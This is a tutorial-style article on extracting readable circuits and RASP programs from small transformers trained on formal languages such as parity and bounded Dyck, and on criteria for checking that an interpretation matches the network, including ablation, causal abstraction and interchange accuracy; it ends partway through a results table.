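# Extracting Readable Circuits from Trained Transformers and Checking That They Match

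## Transformers, formal languages and the circuits sought in them

A transformer is a kind of neural network that takes a sequence of symbols and outputs predictions, usually about which symbol comes next. Training adjusts thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are accurate. Nobody writes the network's procedure by hand, and looking at the weights reveals almost nothing about how it gets its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure from the weights. Some researchers in the field study very small transformers trained on artificial languages, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. They look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that produces a given behaviour. They also look for an interpretation of the circuit, which consists of a readable algorithm and a statement of which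 component computes each step.

The word "circuit" in this sense comes from the Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles that tried to reverse-engineer image recognition networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to language models, beginning with transformers of at most two layers. It compared the task to recovering source code from a compiled program. Half a year earlier, *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) had started from programs instead, introducing RASP, a small programming language made up of operations that a transformer can perform. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by extracting RASP programs from trained transformers.

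### The network as a graph

Huang and colleagues train networks in the style of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with one, two or four layers. Each position in the input string holds a vector, a list of 16, 64 or 256 numbers depending on the network. At the start the vector at position i is the sum of two learned vectors, one for the symbol that stands there (the token embedding) and one for the position itself (the position embedding):

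y(i) = E(symbol at i) + P(i)

This sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole network. Every later component reads the total and adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

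weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum of exp(score(i, k)) over all k up to i

The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by these weights and multiplied by one more matrix. The sum stops at i because GPT-2 uses a causal mask, which prevents each position from drawing on later ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, while its value and output matrices separately determine what it carries over from them. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can study each on its own.

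A small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), follows the heads. It applies the same nonlinear function to each position separately, so it can transform the information at a position but cannot move information between positions. Before the heads and again before the MLP, layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales the result. This division makes it harder to multiply the model's matrices together, because the divisor changes with the input. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one number per symbol, and a higher logit means a stronger prediction.

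A transformer can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component has an edge to every later component. A network with one layer and one head has four nodes (embedding, head, MLP, output) and six edges. The number of routes through the graph grows quickly with depth. In a network of four layers with four heads each, ignoring the MLPs, information can pass through any one of the four heads at each layer or skip the layer. That gives five options per layer and 5⁴ = 625 routes from input to output. Most of the work described in later sections is finding the few routes that matter.

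### Parity, a+b+c+ and bounded brackets

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a formal language is any set of strings, usually an infinite one. A recogniser accepts or rejects a given string. The simplest recogniser is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of current state and incoming symbol. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it, and all three examples below are regular.

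Parity is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. Some authors use an even number instead, but the choice doesn't matter. An automaton needs two states to recognize parity, and it switches between them at each 1. Parity is awkward because flipping any single bit, in a string of any length, reverses the answer.

Each string in the language a+b+c+ consists of one or more a's, then one or more b's, then one or more c's. The language is strictly local, meaning that the latest symbol alone determines what may follow. After a comes a or b, after b comes b or c, and after c comes another c or the end of the string. Huang and colleagues use a version that extends the pattern to e.

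Dyck languages consist of correctly nested brackets. With one pair of brackets, written a for "open" and b for "close", the language with nesting depth at most n is defined recursively as D(n) = (a D(n−1) b)*, where the star means any number of repetitions and D(0) holds only the empty string. So D(1) contains ab and abab, and D(2) adds strings such as aabb. Equivalently, a string is in D(n) exactly when the number of a's minus the number of b's, counted from the left, never falls below zero or rises above n, and finishes at zero. An automaton for depth four therefore needs five states, one for each possible value of the difference. Without a limit on depth, no finite automaton can recognize the language.

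### How to put the question

Experimenters can train a network on a formal language using different tasks, and the choice of task affects which circuits they can find in it. Given the string aab and the language a+b+c+, for example, one task is to decide whether the string belongs to the language (it doesn't, because it has no c). Another is to predict which symbols can come next (b or c).

| Format | What the network outputs | Correct answer for aab |
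|---|---|---|
| Membership | One probability, after the last symbol | Reject (no c yet) |
| Next-token prediction | A probability for every symbol, at every position | Depends on how often each continuation occurs in the training strings |
| Allowed next symbols | A yes or no for every symbol, at every position | At the start: a. After a: a or b. After aa: a or b. After aab: b or c |

Formal language theory states its results in terms of membership, and Butoi and colleagues argue that experiments should do the same. They criticise an earlier study by Delétang and colleagues for training networks to map strings to strings and then drawing conclusions about the Chomsky hierarchy, a ranking of languages by the machine needed to recognise them. The difficulty with membership is choosing negative examples, because a random string of brackets is almost always so badly wrong that a network can reject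 it on superficial grounds. Butoi and colleagues make half of their proposed negatives by applying a few random edits to valid strings, which gives much harder cases. Huang and colleagues report that this method helped, but that their networks still learned shortcuts on the bounded Dyck languages.

They switched to predicting the set of allowed next symbols, which needs only valid strings for training. A string belongs to the language exactly when each symbol is allowed where it appears and the string is allowed to end after the last one. A network that predicts the correct set after every valid prefix therefore also decides membership, because the first illegal symbol always follows a valid prefix.

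Next-token prediction suits tasks with an answer to write out, such as sorting or copying. The input comes first, then a separator, then the answer, and the training loss is computed only on what follows the separator. Huang and colleagues also treat parity this way, with a single 0 or 1 as the answer. Parity would be an odd task if the model had to predict the set of allowed next symbols, because 0 and 1 are always both allowed and the only difficulty would be deciding whether the string may end.

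### What the theory gives in advance

The first advantage of formal languages over English text is that the correct answer can be computed for every string, whatever its length. An automaton does this in time proportional to the string's length, so a researcher can test a network, or a proposed account of how it works, on strings far longer than any in the training data.

The second is a body of theorems about which languages a transformer can express. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys them. The results concern strings of unlimited length, because a cap on length makes every language finite and removes the differences between them. They also depend heavily on how the proof idealises attention. If each head puts all its weight on the single highest-scoring position ("hard attention"), the transformer can recognise only languages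 in the class AC⁰. These are the languages that AND, OR and NOT gates can decide in a fixed number of layers, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with the string's length. (Complexity theorists also call these gate diagrams circuits, in a different sense from the one above.) Parity is the classic example of a language outside AC⁰. Bounded Dyck and a+b+c+ are inside it, and Angluin and colleagues proved that transformers with one variant of hard attention can recognise both.

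Strobl and colleagues compare the assumptions behind two results on parity for transformers with softmax attention, the kind that real networks use, and the results are compatible because they use different criteria for success. Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer by hand that recognises parity, in the sense that its output lands on the correct side of one half. Hahn proved that softmax transformers cannot do so if their predictions must come arbitrarily close to the truth as strings get longer. A rough intuition is that a head which spreads its attention over n symbols gives each a weight of about 1/n, so the effect of flipping one bit shrinks as the string grows, even though the flip always reverses the correct answer.

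These theorems are about what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training will find that setting, and for parity it mostly does not. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The best parity network of Huang and colleagues, chosen from many training configurations, was right on 93.9% of strings in the range of lengths it was trained on and 63.2% of strings with 101 to 150 symbols, where guessing would give about half.

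### RASP and the most frequent symbol

A RASP program works on sequences that are all as long as the input. It starts with two, the input symbols (*tokens*) and their positions (*indices*). Elementwise operations, such as adding two sequences, act on each position separately. Moving information between positions requires two operations, *select* and *aggregate*. *Select* compares every position with every other and builds a square table of true and false entries, where each row marks the positions that one position draws on. *Aggregate* then averages a sequence over the marked positions in each row. *Tracr* (2023), which presents a compiler from RASP into transformer weights, gives an example with the values 10, 20 and 30. The first row marks the first position, the second marks nothing, and the third marks the first two positions. The output is 10, 0, 15.

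The language's constructs correspond fairly directly to parts of the network. Sequences represent the contents of the residual stream, elementwise operations represent MLPs, and a select–aggregate pair represents an attention head. The language leaves out loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

Finding the most frequent symbol in a string over a, b and c takes one selector and a comparison (the last line is in English, and stands for an elementwise operation):

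```
everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
share_a = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "a" else 0)
share_b = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "b" else 0)
share_c = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if tokens == "c" else 0)
answer  = the symbol with the largest share
```

On the string cabcc, the first line asks whether 1 equals 1, which is true for every pair of positions, so each position selects all five. The second line marks each a with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, which averages to 0.2. The b's also average 0.2. The c's give 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which has the highest average, 0.6.

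A transformer can do the same with a single head, since all three averages use the same selector. If the head's scores are all equal, softmax gives each of the five symbols a weight of 0.2. If each position's value vector marks its symbol, the head outputs (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), a histogram of the string. The unembedding matrix can then pass each entry to the logit of its symbol. If it also multiplies the entries by ten, the logits are 2, 2 and 6, and softmax gives c a probability of about 96%. A different positive multiplier would change how confident the prediction is, but not which symbol is most likely.

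Under a causal mask the histogram builds up from left to right:

| Position | Symbol | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | c | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | c | 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

The network has to answer at the last position, the only one that can attend to the whole string. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) writes the RASP operations as short Python functions, with the causal mask as the default, and includes a program for this same task. Huang and colleagues extracted essentially this algorithm from trained networks as three lines in their own RASP dialect, which average the tokens uniformly, project the result onto the logits and apply softmax.

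Attention gives the proportion of each symbol in a string, not its raw count. Proportions are enough to find the most frequent symbol, but a program that needs a count can get one by using a marker that occurs exactly once, at the start of the string. The marker's proportion is one divided by the string's length, so dividing another symbol's proportion by it gives that symbol's count. Weiss and colleagues compute the length of the input in much the same way.

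A RASP program that solves a task shows that a transformer could solve it that way, but not that a trained one does. For example, Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting needs two layers, so they expected one-layer networks to do worse. The one-layer networks reached 99.0% accuracy on average, or 99.9% with a second head, against 99.8% for two layers. From the fairly even attention patterns, they concluded that the smaller networks had learned another method, which was to count how often each symbol of the small alphabet occurs and then write the symbols out in order.

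### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to find out which parts of a trained network its predictions depend on. They replace a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on some other input, and run the rest of the network as usual. The choice of replacement matters a good deal. If the predictions change, they depended on that component. In the network just described, replacing the head's output with a constant would leave the last position with only its own symbol, and the answers would stop following the majority. Replacing the position embeddings with a constant would change nothing, because the head treats all positions alike. Researchers can also ablate a single edge by replacing a head's output in the input to one later component and leaving it unchanged for the others. Ablation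 can miss components that matter, because when two heads do the same job, each can look unnecessary while the other is running. It also doesn't show what a necessary component computes.

### Subgraphs, programs and automata

A search by ablation produces a subgraph, a list of the components and edges that have to stay. For the most-frequent-symbol network, the subgraph would run from the token embedding to the head and from the head to the output. This is correct but uninformative, because a head that put nearly all its weight on any c's in the string, and so detected only whether there was one, would have exactly the same subgraph. The interpretation that the head attends uniformly and computes a histogram has to be found separately.

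Each line of a program names an operation, so the program is already an interpretation. Huang and colleagues add that a program covers strings of every length, whereas the subgraphs that standard methods find tend to be tied to one input template and one length. That objection applies mainly to graphs with a separate node for each position. A graph with one node per head is not tied to a length, and Huang and colleagues themselves prune such graphs on inputs of up to 150 symbols. Graphs and programs still differ, however. When they trained ten networks on the most-frequent-symbol task from different random starting points, they got seven different pruned graphs but only one program.

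Automata are the third kind of object one can extract, and the oldest. Weiss and colleagues trace their extraction from recurrent networks back to 1996. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal vector, so that vector is a natural place to look for the automaton's states. A transformer instead processes all positions at once, layer by layer. The two-state automaton for parity could agree with a transformer on every string tested even if nothing inside the network switches between two states at each 1. Some tasks, such as naming the most frequent symbol in strings of any length, have no finite automaton. A machine that reads from left to right would have to keep counts that can grow without limit, whereas one attention head can do the task by averaging.

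## Deciding what it means for a circuit to match the network

Even short programs can give the same output on every input while following different procedures. For example, one program computes the parity of three bits as (x1 xor x2) xor x3 and another as x1 xor (x2 xor x3), where xor gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. Their outputs match on all eight inputs, but only the first program computes x1 xor x2 as an intermediate step. If a network works like the second program and a researcher describes it as the first, comparing outputs will not reveal the mistake.

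So "the circuit matches the network" can mean several things. From the weakest claim to the strongest:

1. The circuit or program gives the network's outputs on a sample of inputs.
2. The circuit still gives them when the researcher ablates everything outside it.
3. The circuit also contains everything the network uses for the task, and no idle parts.
4. Each variable of the interpretation corresponds to a state of the network, so that changing one has the effect that changing the other predicts.
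5. A proof shows that the agreement holds for every input in a stated domain.

The order is only rough, because a proof can extend any of the first four claims. Checking eight strings proves that the two parity programs always give the same output, but it does not show which one the network resembles.

### Agreement with the network, not with the language

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, express the first claim as a circuit error:

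error(C) = 1 − (number of inputs x in X with C(x) = M(x)) / (number of inputs in X)

Here M(x) is the network's output on input x, C(x) is the circuit's, and X is the set of inputs tested. A circuit that disagrees with the network on 3 of 200 strings has an error of 0.015. For programs extracted from networks that predict at several positions, match accuracy is a strict measure of agreement: the fraction of strings on which the program makes the same prediction as the network at every scored position.

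The formula does not include the correct answer for x, so an interpretation has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Huang and colleagues' best parity network was wrong on more than a third of long strings. A program that computes parity perfectly would disagree with it on all of those strings, so it would be a bad description of the network even though it describes the language well. The test inputs need no labels, because the interpretation is compared with the network's own outputs. When a network is almost always right, any correct program will agree with it almost everywhere, even if the two work differently inside.

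### Sufficient, complete and minimal circuits

The usual tests for the second and third claims come from a study of a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the part of GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many such sentences. Write F(M) for the whole network's average. F(C) is the average when only the circuit C runs normally and every attention head outside it outputs its mean over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit is sufficient if this gap is small:

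sufficiency gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

Wang and colleagues call this criterion faithfulness. Their circuit of 26 attention heads scored within 0.46, or 13%, of the network's score of 3.56.

A gap between averages can hide errors that cancel out. A circuit that is too confident on half the sentences and not confident enough on the other half could have a gap of zero. Circuits can also overshoot. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the intact language model had a margin of 0.55 on one kind of label, and a circuit of 189 heads running alone had a margin of 0.89. The circuit did the task better than the model, which makes it a less accurate description of the model. A sufficiency gap is also hard to interpret without baselines. In the same paper, a smaller set of 79 heads fell 0.28 short of the intact margin, while a random set of about the same size from the same layers fell 0.65 short,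 and keeping no heads gave a shortfall of 0.69.

A sufficient circuit may still leave out half of what the network does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that runs two copies of the same procedure, C1 and C2, and succeeds if either one does. C1 alone is sufficient. To detect the missing half, they remove the same set of nodes K from the circuit and from the network. The circuit is complete if the two remain similar for every choice of K within the circuit:

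incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a researcher proposes C1 as the circuit. If K is all of C1, removing K leaves the circuit empty, so it fails the task, while the network still has C2 and succeeds. If K is empty, the formula reduces to the sufficiency gap, so every complete circuit is also sufficient.

Completeness alone would allow a circuit padded with irrelevant nodes, up to the whole network. Minimality rules this out by requiring that for each node v there is some K, not containing v, for which this difference is large:

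minimality(v) = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The formula includes K to account for redundancy. In the circuit made of C1 and C2, removing one node from C1 has no effect unless C2 is also removed.

GPT-2 small has redundancy of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and then tested it for completeness. They could not try every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave only small differences, but a greedy search found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the network's score. Every node passed the minimality test, though the weakest changed the score by only about 1%.

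They also tested a naive circuit without the backup heads. Its performance was within 0.1 of the network's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so ranking the two by sufficiency alone would have favored the naive one. But random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. The greedy search found similarly large differences in both circuits.

Like any ablation, these tests do not establish what a node computes. In the parity network, the node that holds x2 xor x3 gets the same result even if the researcher mislabels it as x1 xor x2.

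### Giving each variable a place in the network

Testing the labels requires an alignment map, a rule for which activations stand for which variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both the network and the interpretation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and fixes its value. The alignment map gives each variable in the interpretation a separate group of activations and a function that translates those activations into the variable's value. For instance, the combined activations of four neurons might translate to "true" or "false". Some activations can be left out of the map.

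Write τ for the translation of a whole network state, and ω for the matching translation of interventions. The interpretation is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(network's state after i) = interpretation's state after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the interpretation.

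Méloux and colleagues use a related condition, the consistent mapping, to check one step of the algorithm at a time:

```
values of the inputs  ---- algorithm ---->  value of the variable
to this step
        ^                                          ^
        | translate                                | translate
        |                                          |
activations for       ---- network ------>  activations for
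those inputs                                the variable
```

Two routes lead from the bottom left corner to the top right. We can translate first and then apply the algorithm's step, or run the network first and then translate. The mapping is consistent if both routes always end at the same value, in which case mathematicians say the diagram commutes.

No translation can make the diagram commute for the mislabelled parity network. Suppose the node holds only x2 xor x3. The strings 010 and 110 leave it in the same state, because x2 xor x3 is 1 for both. But x1 xor x2 is 1 for the first string and 0 for the second, so no function can compute it from the node's state. Geiger and colleagues point out that this can happen whenever a researcher derives the translation from example inputs, and that causal abstraction then fails for that alignment.

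### Interchange accuracy on three bits

Causal abstraction either holds or fails, and an interpretation of a trained network will rarely be perfect. Interchange accuracy turns it into a score. The researcher runs the network on a source input and records the activations N that supposedly hold the variable V. They then run the network on a base input, but with the recorded activations inserted. They do the same with V in the interpretation, and compare the two outputs:

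interchange accuracy = share of pairs (base, source) for which
M(base, with N taken from source) = H(base, with V taken from source)

H is the interpretation. If the base and the source are the same string, the swap changes nothing, so interchange accuracy includes the weakest claim, ordinary output agreement, as a special case. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness.

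For the parity network, V is x1 xor x2 and N is the node that really holds x2 xor x3. Take the base 011 and the source 010. The interpretation takes x1 xor x2 = 1 from the source and x3 = 1 from the base, and predicts 1 xor 1 = 0. The network takes x2 xor x3 = 1 from the source and x1 = 0 from the base, and gives 0 xor 1 = 1. With the source 110 both give 1. Here are all eight sources for the base 011:

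| Source | x1 xor x2 in source | Interpretation predicts | x2 xor x3 in source | Network gives | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The two agree exactly when x1 xor x3 has the same value in the source and the base. This holds for 32 of the 64 possible pairs, so interchange accuracy is 50%, which is chance level. Behavioural agreement for the same network and interpretation is 100%.

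The score depends on which pairs the researcher tries. If the researcher had used only palindromes (000, 010, 101 and 111), x1 would always equal x3, the two intermediate values would coincide, and the wrong interpretation would score 100%. Geiger and colleagues treat interchange accuracy as one of a family of measures that each require three choices: how to compare two states, which interventions to draw, and how to summarise the results. Interchange accuracy compares final outputs and takes the average. Taking the worst case would be stricter, and might suit a setting where a single failure matters. Causal scrubbing, a related test, replaces activations in ways that should leave the behaviour unchanged if the interpretation is right. Even with a perfect interchange score, an interpretation may not be the only one that fits, as Méloux and colleagues found in very small networks.

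Geiger and colleagues also give an example in which the abstraction is exact. The task is to decide, given four shapes, whether the first two are equal, whether the last two are equal, and then whether those two answers agree. They set a small network's weights by hand to compute it in that order. If the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square and the source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, the correct answer for both is "false", because each has one equal pair and one unequal pair. Replacing the base's value for the first pair with the source's makes both pairs count as unequal, so the answer becomes "true" in both the algorithm and the network. Neither input produces that answer by itself, so this match is better evidence about the internal steps than matching answers on unmodified inputs.

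With three possible shapes there are only 81 inputs, and Geiger and colleagues could check every interchange intervention, including the 531,441 that combine a base with two sources. This is the fifth claim in its simplest form:

for every base and source in D: M(base, with N taken from source) = H(base, with V taken from source)

where D is the stated domain. The corresponding guarantee for outputs is that C(x) = M(x) for every x in D. Once strings get long, nobody can run through them all, and a proof has to work from the weights instead.

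### Four axioms and a transformer for 2-SAT

Interchange accuracy still judges internal steps by their effect on the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that it never directly compares the intermediate values themselves. They cut the network into successive components, cut the interpretation into the same number of steps, and compare them at every cut. A function α translates activations into readable values, and a second function γ translates readable values back into activations. Each of their four axioms requires two quantities to be equal for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs:

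```
1. Prefix equivalence:       α(T[i])  =  H[i]
2. Component equivalence:    α(T[i])  =  h[i](α(T[i-1]))
3. Prefix replaceability:    M        =  R[i](γ(H[i]))
4. Component replaceability: M        =  R[i](γ(h[i](α(T[i-1]))))
```

T[i] is the output of the network's first i components, and H[i] is the output of the interpretation's first i steps. The i-th step alone is h[i], R[i] is the rest of the network after component i, and M is the network's normal output. The second axiom, for example, checks whether one step of the interpretation produces the network's next state when given the network's own previous state. The fourth checks whether the final answer stays the same when the result of that step is put back into the network.

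Checking the first and third axioms requires running the interpretation from the beginning, so these checks catch errors that build up. Five steps that are each wrong on 4% of inputs could together be wrong on as many as 20%. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from the share of test inputs that fail, and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

One test case for the axioms is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as (x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2), the network must decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. Each formula has ten clauses and at most five variables, so there are at most 32 possible assignments. The network answers correctly on 99.76% of test formulas.

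In Palumbo and colleagues' interpretation, the first layer parses the formula by collecting each clause's contents at the position of the clause's second variable. The second layer then does a brute-force search. In its MLP, 34 of the 512 neurons matter, and they switch on or off according to which assignments satisfy the formula. If any of them switches on strongly, the network outputs "satisfiable". The paper describes these neurons in two ways. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of assignments and has it switch on if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, because certain neurons become less active when some assignments satisfy the formula.

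| Step of the interpretation | Internal value differs (axiom 2) | Final answer changes (axiom 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate, with lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Evaluate, with decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
| Combine the neurons with "or" | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The lists give the wrong internal state on 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the trees, counting a state as wrong if any of its 34 neurons is wrong. Yet the lists affect the final answer less, so testing outputs alone would favor the description that is less accurate about the inside of the network. Run from start to finish, the version with lists disagrees with the network on about 0.29% of formulas. This low rate is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the network is wrong on 0.24% of test formulas, so any correct 2-SAT solver would disagree with it about that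 often.

The results also depend on how Palumbo and colleagues chose to translate. They count (x0 or x1) and (x1 or x0) as the same clause; otherwise, the parser's error would be 84.9%. This seems reasonable, since the order hardly affects the second layer. Their handling of activation strength is harder to accept. A neuron counts as "on" when its activation exceeds 0.5, but γ sets such neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the final answer changes on 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the trees. The network evidently responds to how strongly a neuron fires, which an on/off description leaves out.

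The problem is worse when the intermediate values are continuous. Palumbo and colleagues also re-examined an account by Nanda and colleagues of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The account matches perfectly if intermediate values count as equal whenever they have the same effect on later steps, but its second step fails on every input if they count as equal only when they agree after rounding to one decimal place.

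### Fidelity and readability

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an approximately faithful interpretation. An interpretation A is η-faithful to a circuit K on a set of inputs S if A is a causal abstraction of K and

error between A(x) and K(x) ≤ η for inputs x in S

Any circuit satisfies this definition with η = 0 when it serves as its own interpretation, because the alignment map pairs each activation with itself and every intervention has exactly the predicted effect. The definition doesn't require a circuit to be small, so the whole network can count as a circuit and serve as its own interpretation. We learn nothing from that interpretation because it is as hard to read as the network.

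The other extreme is a causal model with a single variable, which goes straight from the input to the output. It reproduces every answer but doesn't describe how the network computes them. "The network computes the parity of three bits" is an interpretation of this kind, and it is true of both programs at the start of this section. A researcher has fewer chances to refute an interpretation that specifies fewer internal steps.

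Sun and Toneva measure this with interpretive compression, the greatest distance between any two circuits that the same interpretation describes. A circuit that interprets itself under a single fixed alignment has a compression of zero, because no other circuit fits. For the one-variable model with no restriction on the alignment, any circuit fits, so compression is at its maximum. A useful interpretation falls somewhere in between, but the formula doesn't determine where. Compression is also not quite the same as readability, which is how easily a person can follow the interpretation. Palumbo and colleagues leave readability out of their axioms because they consider it subjective and dependent on the domain.

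In the 2-SAT network, replacing the decision trees with plain lists makes the 34 neurons easier to understand but raises the error in predicting their states by almost 13 percentage points. The lists are good enough for predicting the network's answer, but the trees would be better for editing a particular neuron.

An interpretation with known gaps can still predict something new about a network. Wang and colleagues' circuit finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, which suggests that the network should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, the share of cases in which GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the other name, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough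 effort.

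## Choosing and training a network that can be read

Researchers who study small transformers usually train the networks themselves, so they can pick one that will be easier to read. Two networks with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how much of their procedure anyone can recover. Researchers can adjust ordinary settings, such as the number of layers or the random seed. More drastically, they can restrict the architecture until most of what it can learn is readable, but this lowers accuracy, takes more computing power, or both.

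### Ordinary settings

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 2,160 small Transformer Programs on nine tasks, including sorting, addition and bracket matching. A Transformer Program is a restricted kind of transformer (described below) that converts into Python code. Lee and colleagues also wrote a program by hand that adds two n-digit numbers. It uses n + 2 layers because a carry may have to pass through every column, but they don't claim that this is the minimum. A network with fewer layers may learn a different algorithm, just as Weiss and colleagues' one-layer networks learned to sort by counting.

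Spare capacity tends to clutter the extracted code. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, trained a network to add each number in a sequence to the one before it, and two of its heads learned to fetch the previous number. The output weighted one head's copy at 1.00 and the other's at 0.01, so the second head does almost nothing, but it still takes up lines of code. A mild penalty on the output weights removed much of this redundancy.

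The position encoding affects which attention patterns are simple. If every position has its own learned vector, a head that looks one place back must learn to do so separately for each position. Zhang and colleagues add a number to each attention score that depends only on the distance between the two positions, so a single setting covers looking one place back from any position. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) omits position embeddings from most of its networks, with little effect on the loss. Some earlier networks in that work received positions in separate channels that later layers could read but not overwrite, and the heads' activations became sparser and easier to interpret.

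A circuit can also be wrong on cases missing from the training strings. In one of Lee and colleagues' tasks, the network labels each symbol with the number of times it occurs in a string of up to seven symbols, drawn from an alphabet of six. Only one in 46,656 random strings of seven repeats a single symbol throughout, and the training data contained none. One network scored 100% on the test sample but labelled each symbol in a string of seven 4s as 6 instead of 7. Its code counts to seven correctly, but the final classifier has no label for seven. After Lee and colleagues added examples with large counts, all five retrained networks were right on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs. Training lengths also affect whether a short program can be extracted at all, as a later section discusses.

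Even with identical settings, the random seed can determine whether a trained network contains a good algorithm to find. On one counting task, accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% across five seeds. Only one of five sorting networks trained with the same recipe passed an exhaustive check. An interpretation of one network therefore may not apply to another trained the same way.

The last choice is when to stop training. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improved their networks' predictions but generally made the circuits for individual tasks larger, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not be the most readable.

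### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted the transformer so that its parts correspond to statements in a program. The residual stream is a set of separate named variables instead of a single running total. Each component writes its result to a new variable, which no later component overwrites. A variable is either categorical, such as a symbol, or numerical, such as a count.

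Each attention head chooses which variables to read and applies a learned matching rule to them. A categorical head copies a value from one matching position, while a numerical head adds up the values at all matching positions. For the counting task, the extracted code looks roughly like this:

```
def rule(query_symbol, key_symbol):
    if query_symbol == "4":
        return key_symbol == "4"
    ...                            # further branches for other symbols

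matches = select(tokens, tokens, rule)
counts  = aggregate_sum(matches, ones)
```

An MLP reads a few variables at one position and outputs a category. Since the inputs have finitely many combinations, the extraction can try them all and write the MLP as a lookup table. The last step is a linear classifier with real-valued weights, which is less tidy than a lookup table. It adds up a score for each possible answer, and the program outputs the answer with the highest score.

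Gradient descent can't adjust a discrete choice directly, so training starts with mixtures of the options. Suppose a head can read either of two variables, with scores of 1.0 and 0.5. The weights on the variables are the softmax of the scores divided by a temperature. At Lee and colleagues' starting temperature of 3.0, the head would use about 54% of the first variable and 46% of the second (ignoring the random noise that the method adds). At their final temperature of 0.01, it would use almost only the first. Extraction then keeps the top option for every choice.

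A network can lose a lot of accuracy at this point, because later components have adapted to the mixtures. In one addition run, the soft network got 90.50% of answers entirely right at epoch 71. The program extracted from the same checkpoint scored 14.16%, under slightly different scoring rules. By the end of the 500-epoch run, when the choices had hardened, accuracy was 56.12%.

Lee and colleagues also found that the usual way of scoring these networks, by individual output symbols, makes them look better than they are. Their results for the best of 240 networks on each task, before any changes to the training data, include:

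| Task | Output symbols correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
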